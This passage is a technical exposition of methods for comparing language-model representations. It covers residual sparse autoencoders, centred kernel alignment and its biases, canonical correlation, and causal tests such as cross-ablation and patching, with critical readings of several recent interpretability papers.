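Much of what a later layer holds was already in the residual stream at earlier layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used regression to remove the part predictable from an earlier layer before training sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries of directions described earlier. They fitted a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next and trained the later layer's autoencoder on what the map did not predict. They then added the map's prediction back to reconstruct the full activation.

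They fitted each map on 500,000 tokens. This is enough for Pythia-1.4B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, because the regression would remove only about 0.4% of the variance by overfitting.

Depending on how many directions each activation could use, the residual autoencoders reconstructed 78–86% of the original variance in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 82–90% for ordinary ones. But the residual autoencoders had less redundant dictionaries and preserved the model's predictions better when each one received the model's original activations. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing several layers in sequence increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residual autoencoders and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. Variance explained was therefore a poor guide to how much the remainder mattered for the model's output.

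The remainder is the part of a layer's representation that a linear map from an earlier layer can't predict. Poduval and colleagues describe it as what is new at the layer, but the two can differ. If a layer reads s and a from separate axes and writes their sum to a third, the regression predicts the sum exactly and removes it, even though the layer computed it. Conversely, information that the earlier layer already held in nonlinear form stays in the remainder and looks new. If A and B are at different layers, an empty remainder could therefore mean that the later layer copied A or that it computed B from the same inputs.

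The residual dictionaries were also worse at one task that depends on separating correlated signals. The researchers deleted the dictionary directions associated with a misleading attribute and scored how well this removed the attribute while preserving the useful signal. In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary autoencoders scored higher at every setting when the deletions covered all selected layers at once. With 160 active directions, for example, they scored −0.013, against −0.124 for the residual dictionaries. Poduval and colleagues suggest that deleting residual features at several layers can also remove useful signal.

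## Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs with similar activations at one site also have similar activations at the other, and gives a score from 0 to 1. It requires no fitting, whereas regressing one site on another means fitting a map with millions of weights.

### Building the score from pairs of inputs

The researcher runs the same n inputs through the model and records two sets of activations, X and Y. The calculation has four steps:

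1. Match the rows, so that row i of X and row i of Y come from the same input.
2. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both are n × n, and entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large when both inputs differ from the average in the same direction.
4. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and normalise:

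CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between K and L. CKA is therefore a cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. X and Y can have different numbers of columns.

Suppose one site holds (s, a) and another holds (s, b), where s, a and b are the signals from the earlier example. Four inputs are enough to show the arithmetic:

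| Input | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each signal has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. At both sites, every input has a similarity of 2 with itself. At the first site, inputs 1 and 4 are opposites, as are 2 and 3, and each pair has a similarity of −2. At the second site, the opposite pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. All other similarities are 0. Only the four diagonal entries are nonzero in both K and L, so the products of their matching entries add up to 4 × 4 = 16. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 32, so CKA is 16/32 = 0.5.

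Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give an equivalent formula that uses covariances between coordinates:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a factor that cancels, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one site and every coordinate of the other. In the example, the only nonzero covariance is between s and itself, so the numerator is 1. Each site's own covariance matrix is the identity, which has norm √2, so the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2 and CKA is again 0.5. If each site has one column, CKA is the squared correlation.

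### Rotation, scaling and stretching

Rotating X with a matrix U leaves K unchanged, because XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Scaling X by a constant only rescales K, and the normalisation cancels this. Centring removes the effect of adding the same vector to every row. CKA can therefore compare layers or token positions that store the same information in different coordinates. If a layer maps (s, a, b) to (a, b, s), cosines between the two layers' readouts are misleading, but CKA between the layers is 1.

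Other linear maps do change the score. This table shows CKA between (s, a) and (s, b) after rescaling s:

| | s rescaled at both sites | s rescaled at the first site only |
|---|---|---|
| Tripled | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut to a third | 0.01 | 0.08 |

For example, tripling s at both sites gives a numerator of 9² = 81 and a denominator of 9² + 1 = 82. Rescaling s doesn't change which quantities a linear probe without a penalty on its weights can decode from each site. But CKA can be close to 1 or close to 0 depending on how strongly the sites store the signal they share.

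Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity on the grounds that gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance, and that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components. The defence is weaker for two quantities in one model, because a later layer may well have learned the larger weights it needs to read a low-variance signal, and the signal can then matter a lot to the output.

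CKA may be too lenient in another respect. A site and its rotated copy score 1, but a frozen probe trained on one can fail completely on the other. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) argues that CKA is poorly suited to explaining zero-shot transfer, in which a model trained on a task in one language performs it in another. It proposes instead averaging the correlations between matching neurons, which gives a score that depends on the coordinates.

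### Which activations to compare

CKA is always 1 when both quantities come from the same activations, so it is only informative for comparing different sites, conditions, or parts of one site.

A researcher can compare parts of the activations at one site by projecting them onto two subspaces. Projecting (s, a, b) onto the first two axes, and separately onto the first and third, gives the two matrices of the example and a CKA of 0.5. For single readouts, CKA is just the squared correlation between their scores, so it adds no new information. The scores for A = s + a and B = s + b have a correlation of 0.5, so their CKA is 0.25.

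The full activations at two different sites include everything else the model represents there. Suppose two sites share nine signals of equal variance, and each also has its own confidence signal. CKA is 0.9, even though the two confidence signals are unrelated.

The residual stream also raises CKA between layers, because a later layer's activation contains the earlier one. If the layers in between add an unrelated update with a tenth of the earlier activation's variance in every direction, CKA is 1/1.1 = 0.91. Kornblith and colleagues observed a related pattern in ResNets, image networks that also add updates to a running vector. Activations recorded after an addition resembled one another but not those inside the blocks that compute the updates.

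Residualising the second site on the first with unpenalised least squares leaves a remainder whose linear CKA with the first site is always zero on the inputs used for the fit. The remainder has zero covariance with every column of X, the first site's activations, so every term in the CKA numerator is zero. On new inputs, or with a ridge penalty, a nonzero score may reflect only errors in the regression.

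A linear CKA of zero therefore doesn't show that the remainder is independent of the first site. In the four-input example, regressing (s, b) on (s, a) leaves (0, b), and b equals s × a on every input. The first site completely determines the remainder, but their linear CKA is zero.

A nonlinear kernel can detect this dependence. It replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), where a smaller σ gives more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but none of those experiments involved regression residuals.

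Another variant, which *RL's Razor* (2025) describes, counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours at both sites.

### Canonical correlation as an alternative

Before CKA, researchers often compared networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For (s, a) and (s, b), the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 0.5. Stretching s doesn't change these values, because the weights adjust to compensate.

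The difference between CCA and CKA is in how they weight directions. Let uᵢ be the principal components of X, expressed as unit vectors with one entry per input, let λᵢ be proportional to the variance each one explains, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / (√Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ²)

Setting every λ and μ to 1 gives the mean squared canonical correlation when both sites have the same number of dimensions. CCA therefore gives a direction that is mostly noise the same weight as the largest component. In CKA, a direction with ten times the variance of another at both sites gets a hundred times the weight.

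Because CCA is unaffected by stretching, it can't distinguish between representations when there are too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many independent dimensions as inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, even random activations would generally have canonical correlations of 1.

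"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the methods on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, trained from different starting weights. The test was whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. This is strong evidence that CKA can match layers by depth in such networks. However, all the methods had some success on transformers, and one version of CCA, the mean squared canonical correlation, was among those that did slightly better. CKA's large advantage therefore may not extend to language models.

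CKA results also matched probe results when Kornblith and colleagues compared layers within a single network. They made the image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the layers then closely resembled the last layer as measured by CKA, and the accuracy of probes on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

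CKA uses no probe, but Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that it equals an average agreement between linear decoders. Let z be a target with one number per input. At each site, they choose the weights w that maximise

zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

where b sets the penalty on large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(nb). Up to a constant factor, this is the covariance of each coordinate with the target, so the decoder uses the encoding direction as its readout vector.

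The dot product of the two sites' predictions, Xw and Yv, then measures how well they agree. Its average over random targets, whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ up to a constant. Normalising this sum gives linear CKA. If the penalty applies to the variance of the predictions instead of the size of the weights, the decoder becomes ordinary least squares and the average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation.

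The decoders in the proof behave like ridge regression with a very strong penalty, so they rely on directions with high variance. An unpenalised probe can increase its weights to compensate for a faint signal, so stretching changes CKA but not what the probe can decode.

CKA averages over random targets, so it reveals little about any particular quantity. A random target assigns arbitrary numbers to the inputs, and few such targets correspond to anything the model needs. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a fixed target may be more useful for testing a specific hypothesis. In the example, CKA is 0.5, but the agreement between the two sites depends on the target. With s as the target, both sites predict s and agree perfectly. With a as the target, the second site predicts nothing. With A = s + a as the target, the first site predicts s + a and the second predicts s, and these predictions have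 a correlation of 0.71.

Harvey and colleagues also relate these decoders to Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. They prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the decoders' predictions. The converse can fail when K and L differ in many dimensions. Procrustes analysis is also less sensitive to stretching than CKA, because it doesn't square the covariances. If both sites have the same total variance, the Procrustes similarity score for the example is 0.5. Rescaling s at both sites changes this score to 0.9 or 0.1, compared with 0.99 or 0.01 for CKA.

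None of these scores shows that two systems compute differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on several tasks. CKA and a version of CCA both grouped the networks by architecture. But Harvey and colleagues point out that the networks solved each task with similar dynamics despite their different geometry. Likewise, two sites could have a low CKA because one computation stores its results in different proportions at each.

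### Outliers and dominant components

Because CKA squares covariances, a few inputs can determine the score. For 1,000 inputs and two unrelated sites, each with equal variance in 100 dimensions, CKA is about 0.09, for reasons explained below. If the activation for one input is instead 20 times as long as a typical one at both sites, CKA rises to about 0.9, even though the two sites' activations for the other 999 inputs are as unrelated as before. The long activations don't have to point in the same direction at the two sites, because rotating either site's activations doesn't change CKA.

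Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, report that Davari and colleagues found that shifting a subset of the inputs can change CKA substantially, and that one can manipulate the score without changing the network's behaviour. Moving some points can create a large new principal component without changing the network's classifications, as long as the points don't cross a decision boundary.

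In a language model, the few coordinates with extreme values could also strongly affect the CKA score. Recomputing CKA without the longest activation vectors and without the largest principal component would show how much the score depends on them. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance reduces the problem, but CKA then no longer reflects the coordinates' original sizes.

### Bias from too few inputs

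CKA is too high when there are few inputs. Murphy and colleagues note that it approaches 1 for random matrices as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. Random activations in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so K and L both have large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, which makes the two matrices look alike.

For two unrelated sites with the same effective dimension R, the expected CKA is roughly R/(n + R). A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, R = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which equals d when all d dimensions have equal variance. The approximate chance levels are:

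| Inputs | R = 100 | R = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that, for image models, linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while CKA using an RBF kernel with a small σ needed about 30,000. A study of a language model's confidence may have only a few hundred questions, so a CKA of 0.8 might not be evidence that the two representations are similar.

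The usual correction sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, so that no input is compared with itself, and adjusts for the effect of centring. With K̃ and L̃ for the matrices without their diagonals and 1 for a column of ones, an unbiased estimate of the numerator is

S(X, Y) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA is S(X, Y)/√(S(X, X) S(Y, Y)). It can be negative, and it should be near zero for unrelated sites. In the four-input example, all the agreement comes from the diagonal, and the correction changes the score from 0.5 to −0.5. The formula needs at least four inputs, but a change this large shows that four are far too few for a reliable estimate.

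Debiasing does not remove the bias completely, because CKA is a ratio of estimates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that does have one once it is squared:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

The brackets stand for the average product of matching entries, after centring each matrix and dividing it by the number of coordinates at its site. In the (s, a) and (s, b) example, CKD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

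Xiong and colleagues consider experiments that sample both inputs and neurons. Either can inflate the estimate, because an input or a neuron compared with itself gives a spuriously large value. Their estimator leaves out both kinds of pair. For M inputs and N_X and N_Y neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. They prove that the variance of the estimate is at most

C(CKD² × ε + ε²)

The typical error thus shrinks with the square root of ε when the two representations differ clearly, and with ε when they are identical. This rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so estimating the distance over varied inputs, such as natural images, does not require exponentially more data.

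The theorem gives a rate but no usable error bar, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to make the constant C tight. They recommend bootstrapping, which recomputes the distance on random resamples of inputs and neurons. They caution that bootstrapping is unreliable when the distance is near zero, where a permutation test is one alternative. Someone studying a language model can record every coordinate at a site, so only the inputs are a sample and the correction for repeated neurons is unnecessary.

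CKD also depends on scale, which is a drawback for comparing layers. If the second site holds an exact copy of (s, a) with every activation doubled, CKA is 1 but CKD² is 4.5. Rescaling both sites first would avoid this, but the scale then has to be estimated from the same inputs. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is better than other measures in general.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

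More data does not help if the inputs create the similarity. Two long questions about medicine may have similar activations at any site because their text is similar. Cui and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that the similarity matrices of different networks correlate strongly with the similarities between the raw inputs. The problem was worst in shallow layers, which have done little processing.

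Their deconfounded CKA regresses the input similarity matrix out of both K and L, then compares the residuals. They report that it can distinguish networks with similar functions from random ones, and detect small changes to a model, in cases where earlier measures fail.

Suppose the shared signal s in the example is the length of the question. The input similarity matrix is ssᵀ, and the regression leaves aaᵀ at one site and bbᵀ at the other, so CKA falls from 0.5 to 0. If s is instead the familiarity of the question, the same regression would remove the signal of interest. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which similarities between inputs count as confounds and, for text, how to measure them, for example by length, topic or shared words.

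### Sequence length and averaged activations

Researchers often average the activations over all the tokens of a text and compare two averages by cosine. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) prove that this score depends on the lengths of the texts. They model each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging n tokens keeps μ and divides the noise variance by n, so the averages of long texts lie closer to μ and to one another. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

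1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

In their simulation, d is 4,096, σ is 1 and μ has length 10, so ρ is about 41. Two texts of 100 tokens then have an expected cosine of 0.71. If one text has only 30 tokens, the expected cosine falls to 0.55. The vectors contain no information about content in either case.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Other researchers had reported that code models represent the other languages close to Python. Mitra and Kumar measured this as a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. The ratio of text lengths alone explained 52–75% of the variance in this measure across four models. In CodeLlama-7B, switching from cosine to CKA reduced the variance explained by length and two other predictors from 72% to 13%, and changed the standardised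 coefficient for length from +0.86 to −0.37.

The natural-language test used translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B. Length explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for English and French and 33% for English and German, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA.

The proof establishes the problem with averaged cosines, but the evidence that CKA solves it is weaker. Mitra and Kumar computed CKA with tokens as rows, using only tokens that appear in both texts, and accepted sentence pairs with as few as three shared tokens. With three tokens and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, two unrelated sets of activations would have a CKA of about 0.999. Mitra and Kumar report an average of 0.9997 for Mistral-7B and interpret it as real convergence between languages. A score this high could be mostly bias, and scores that are almost always near 1 have little variation for length to explain.

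The same paper also reports the RV coefficient, an older measure that Kornblith and colleagues identify as equivalent to linear CKA. On the CodeLlama-7B problems, RV gave a length coefficient of +0.51, while CKA gave −0.37. This discrepancy needs checking, because the results should have matched if both calculations used the same centred matrices. A difference in preprocessing may account for part of the reversal.

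Mitra and Kumar also attribute the protection partly to invariance under invertible linear maps, but CKA does not have this invariance. The protection is better explained by the lack of averaging over tokens in their method and by centring, which removes μ. Subtracting the overall mean activation before computing a cosine also removes μ, and is simpler when the texts have no matching tokens.

Their account of when the effect is large also conflicts with their formula. They predict a small effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because its activations share less of a common direction. But a shorter μ makes ρ larger. Under the formula, the effect disappears at both extremes, because the expected cosine is always close to 1 when μ dominates and always close to 0 when μ is negligible.

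CKA could depend on text length if each row is an average over tokens. Averages over short texts are noisier, so they tend to lie further from the overall mean and have more weight in K and L. Recording the activation at a single token, such as the last token of the answer, avoids averaging.

### One model under two system prompts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to compare a model's representations with and without a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text. They ran 100 queries under 20 system prompts in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each query and layer, they computed CKA between the two runs, with the tokens as rows, and then averaged over the queries. They called a layer affected if this average fell below 0.95.

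The share of affected layers depended strongly on the type of prompt. In the 14 smaller models, the averages were:

| Type of prompt | Affected layers |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Professional domain | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang also trained probes to identify the prompt type from the difference between the activations in the two runs. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy and exceeded 85% at every layer, including layers where CKA was near 1. They conclude that models encode safety prompts throughout but make little use of them.

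The probe result shows that two representations can have a CKA near 1 and still differ in a decodable way, but this follows from the centring step in CKA. If a prompt adds the same vector to every token of the query, centring removes it and CKA stays at exactly 1, while a probe on the difference can identify the prompt perfectly. The added vector may still have a large effect on the output, as steering vectors do.

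CKA is also insensitive to small changes of other kinds. Usama and Chang show that its drop below 1 grows with the square of the change's size, so halving the change cuts the drop to about a quarter. If the change is unrelated to the original activations and both have equal variance in all directions, the change must reach about 23% of the activations' length to bring CKA below 0.95. A drop is even harder to detect in their experiments because they had few tokens per query and did not use a debiased estimator.

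The weak effect of safety prompts may also be due to the 100 queries, which covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An instruction to refuse harmful requests is rarely relevant to such queries, whereas a persona affects every answer. Showing that the models process safety prompts shallowly would require a test with harmful requests.

Usama and Chang also report a "CKA correlation" of 0.997 between safety prompts and a prompt telling the model that it has no restrictions, and conclude that the two engage nearly identical pathways. They computed each prompt's CKA with the no-prompt run at every layer and correlated the two resulting series, rather than computing CKA between the two prompted runs. A high correlation means that both prompts lower CKA at the same layers, but they could change the activations there in opposite directions. The CKA between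 the two prompted runs and the cosine between their mean changes from the no-prompt run would be more relevant.

Their other measures help show what CKA leaves out. Across their comparisons, CKA and Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.99. The two measures have the same invariances, so their agreement is weak independent support. CKA's correlation with the cosine between the two runs' raw activations was only 0.03. Unlike CKA, that cosine responds to a constant shift and to rotation.

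The researchers also used activation patching on ten coding queries, replacing activations in the prompted run with those from the run without a prompt. They patched either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest, and measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. Patching the low-CKA layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, the change was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

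This shows that the changes at low-CKA layers affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the high-CKA layers are unimportant. Where the two runs hardly differ, patching replaces an activation with a nearly identical one, so the output would barely change even if the model relied heavily on that layer.

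## Causal tests of shared computation

A causal test changes an activation while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. Cosine similarity, cross-decoding, residualisation and CKA describe only the activations that the model produces without intervention. They can therefore give high scores to two separate mechanisms or low scores to a shared one.

Suppose one attention head writes a quantity to an axis of the residual stream at the token where the model answers, and a different head writes another quantity to the same axis at the token where the model states its confidence. The two encoding directions have a cosine of 1, but no component computes both quantities. Now suppose a single head writes s, and a later feed-forward layer computes A = s + a and B = s + b and stores them on separate axes. The readout vectors for A and B are perpendicular, but both quantities depend on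 the same head.

A model may also fail to use information that a probe can decode. For example, Ding and Zhang's probe decoded the right answer from the activations of models that often answered wrongly.

Researchers can remove a direction to test what later layers read, or remove a component to test what writes the signal. These interventions can give different results. If one head is the source of both A and B, removing A's axis after the feed-forward layer destroys A and leaves B intact, but silencing the head changes both. If two heads write to the same axis, removing that axis damages both A and B, and only silencing the heads one at a time shows that the quantities have separate sources.

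### Removing one quantity's subspace

Cross-ablation removes the subspace found for A and measures the behaviour that depends on B:

1. Estimate A's subspace on training inputs, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span it.
2. Run the model on new inputs for B's task, replacing each activation h at the site with h − UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation on that task.
3. Record how much B's behaviour changes, for example as a loss of accuracy.
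4. Repeat with the control subspaces below.
5. Exchange A and B and run the whole test again.

| Control subspace | What a large effect on B means |
|---|---|
| B's own | The method finds directions that B needs |
| Random, of equal size | B is sensitive to any removal of this size |
| A's, from a separately trained model | The effect isn't specific to this model's own directions |

In the three-signal example, removing A's direction lowers the R² for B from 1 to 0.75, as residualisation did. But removing a random direction in three dimensions eliminates a third of B's variance on average, which is more than the quarter lost here. In 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, removing a random direction would eliminate only 1/4,096 on average, so losing a quarter would be strong evidence that B depends on A's direction.

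The loss in this example is just the squared cosine between the removed direction and B's readout vector. But ablation adds information in a real model, because the model's own later layers compute the output from the representation, rather than a probe that the researcher fitted.

### Patching one quantity's component

Cross-patching moves a component between two runs instead of deleting it. If h₁ is the activation in the run to be changed and h₂ is the activation in the donor run, the patched activation is

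h₁ + UUᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

For the earlier input (s, a, b) = (1, −0.5, 2), A is 0.5 and B is 3. Patching in s = −1 along the first axis lowers both A and B by 2, while patching the second axis changes only A. These results correctly show that s is the shared signal.

Patching along A's own direction can give a false positive. Suppose the donor is (1, 1.5, 2), which differs from the original activation only in a, so B is 3 in both runs. Patching along (1, 1, 0) produces (2, 0.5, 2), which gives A the donor's value of 2.5 but also raises B to 4. This happens because the direction combines s and a, so the patch changes s even though the runs differ only in a. Replacing the whole activation with the donor's leaves B at 3, so comparing the two patches reveals the false positive.

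### Two languages in one small transformer

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) combined cross-decoding, cosine similarity, subspace overlap and cross-ablation in models small enough to control completely. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112, where results wrap around as on a clock. Each model learned the same arithmetic in two "languages" that shared no tokens but were processed by the same attention heads and feed-forward layer. They trained each model on 30% of the number pairs and analysed 20 models per condition, all at least 98% accurate on the remaining pairs.

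For each language, they averaged the final activations over all problems with the same answer to get one vector per answer. They then subtracted each language's overall mean and computed the cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same number. Each language's answer subspace consisted of its eight leading directions of variation, and they measured overlap as the mean cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. For cross-readout, they gave the model a problem in one language and checked whether the highest-scoring number token in the other language was the right answer.

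The accuracy losses in this table come from removing a subspace just before the feed-forward layer:

| | Addition only | Addition and subtraction | Addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-readout accuracy | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.125 |
| Cosine, same answer | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.843 |
| Subspace overlap | 0.944 | 0.855 | 0.924 |
| Loss, other language's subspace | 0.928 | 0.947 | 0.983 |
| Loss, own subspace | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
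| Loss, separately trained model's subspace | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.114 |
| Loss, random subspace | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

With addition alone, the two languages' subspaces nearly coincide, and removing one language's subspace destroys the other's performance almost as thoroughly as removing its own. Cosine similarity and cross-readout alone would suggest that the languages are separate, because the cosine is near zero and cross-readout is close to the chance level of 1/113, or 0.009.

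The mismatch between the languages is possible because addition doesn't determine which number is which. If one language stores every number x as kx + δ, its sums still come out right:

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

There are 12,656 such relabellings, including the trivial one, and each answer changes under at least one of them. In subtraction the offset δ cancels, so a relabelling must leave zero unchanged. The maximum of two numbers depends on their order, so only the trivial relabelling is possible.

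The trained models largely followed this pattern. With addition and subtraction, cross-readout was 0.658 and cosine similarity was 0.792 for the answer zero, compared with 0.006 and 0.032 for the other answers. Training on a second copy of addition, as a control for the extra examples, produced almost no alignment.

The two languages might therefore run the same calculation on relabelled numbers. Neither a cosine of zero between matching answers nor cross-readout at chance would rule this out, because a relabelling with k other than 1 leaves only one of the 113 answers in place. A researcher could test this by recording which number each answer is read as and checking whether one k and one offset fit all the readings. Riemenschneider and Frank do not claim that the trained models follow such a rule, and some of their results count against it. In models trained only on subtraction, no permitted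 relabelling moves zero, yet zero was misread in 9 of 40 reading directions, usually as one consistent wrong number.

Even in models also trained on the maximum task, where the cosine was 0.843, cross-readout accuracy was only 12.5%. Cross-readout uses the other language's output weights to separate 113 candidates, and these weights may fail even when the encoding directions are similar. Frozen transfer succeeded more often on an easier test. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a linear classifier on one language to detect whether a sum was zero, then applied it to the other language without changing the model. The classifier was 76% accurate in models trained on addition and maximum, but only at chance (50%) in those trained on addition alone.

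The controls are strong, but the separately trained model's subspace is effectively another random subspace: it overlaps with the original model's by 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. The low losses still rule out the possibility that every model trained on this task relies on the same coordinates. The maximum task shows why a control is necessary. After the feed-forward layer, removing a random subspace reduced those models' accuracy by 0.234, so only about three quarters of the 0.979 loss from removing the other language's subspace is specific to that subspace.

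That later site is also less informative because only the output weights come after it, and each language has its own, so no shared component remains to read the subspace. The ablation before the feed-forward layer is better evidence of shared processing because both languages pass through that layer. The two languages could still use different neurons within it, and Riemenschneider and Frank acknowledge that they have not shown the two complete circuits to be identical.

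### Overlap and the size of the effect

Large overlap does not always come with large cross-ablation effects, although it did in the arithmetic models. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, estimated two-dimensional subspaces for categories of refusal, such as harmful requests and copyright. They removed one category's subspace and measured the change in a model's preference for refusing requests from another category. The effects were weak for some pairs of categories with high overlap and strong for some with low overlap. Removing one category's subspace could also affect a second category much more than removing the second's affected the first. Overlap cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

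Sharma and colleagues computed overlap after taking out directions related to the general decision to refuse or comply, but the subspaces they removed from the model still contained those directions. The overlap score and the intervention therefore involved different subspaces, which could explain some of the poor prediction.

A more specific test splits A's subspace into directions shared with B's subspace and directions private to A. In the three-signal example, s is shared and a is private, so removing s should damage both quantities, while removing a should damage only A. Sharma and colleagues report that effects between categories are associated with the shared components. If cross-ablation has little effect, any shared part probably matters little. This is the case for Kocielnik and colleagues' directions for self-reported and actual risk-taking.

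### A subspace that many tasks need

Two quantities can depend on the same subspace just because almost every task does. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a subspace in language models during generation, when the model has processed the prompt and is producing one token at a time. They pooled activations from this stage across several tasks, found their principal components, and kept those that accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in every task.

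Removing the resulting 48-dimensional subspace at layer 10, only during generation, lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks by 19.5 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that usually have four options, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 26.5%, close to guessing. Removing a subspace of equal size estimated from the prompt stage changed the average by only 0.2 points, and removing a random one changed it by 0.3. The stage at which a researcher collects activations can therefore determine the result of a cross-ablation.

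Shao and colleagues then restored the removed component to see whether the original answers came back. In Llama-2-7B, removal at layer 10 had changed 449 answers. Restoring the component at only the first generated token recovered 86% of them, compared with 5% for a random subspace. They also report that restoring it at every token recovered all of them, but this just undoes the removal, so we learn little from it about what the component does. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random subspace recovered 50% at the same layer, so the effect was less specific.

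On a set of algebra questions, a component taken from a different question restored the original answers about as often as the component from the same question. The component therefore seems to carry something fairly constant across questions, such as a signal about the answer format, rather than the answer itself. The removal procedure makes this harder to interpret, because Shao and colleagues subtracted the whole projection, including its mean, whereas Riemenschneider and Frank kept the mean activation in place. Part of the damage could come from the missing mean, and replacing the component with its average value would test this.

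If the subspace for stated confidence overlapped with a general channel of this kind, removing the subspace would damage many other behaviours as well as the confidence implied by answer probabilities. A cross-ablation should therefore also test at least one unrelated behaviour. An effect on B is evidence of a specific link to A only if it is clearly larger than the effect on tasks unrelated to either.

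### Comparing the components that two tasks need

A researcher can find and compare the circuits for the two tasks instead of removing directions. A task's circuit is the set of components and edges that the task needs. An edge is a connection from one component to a later one, such as from an attention head to a feed-forward layer.

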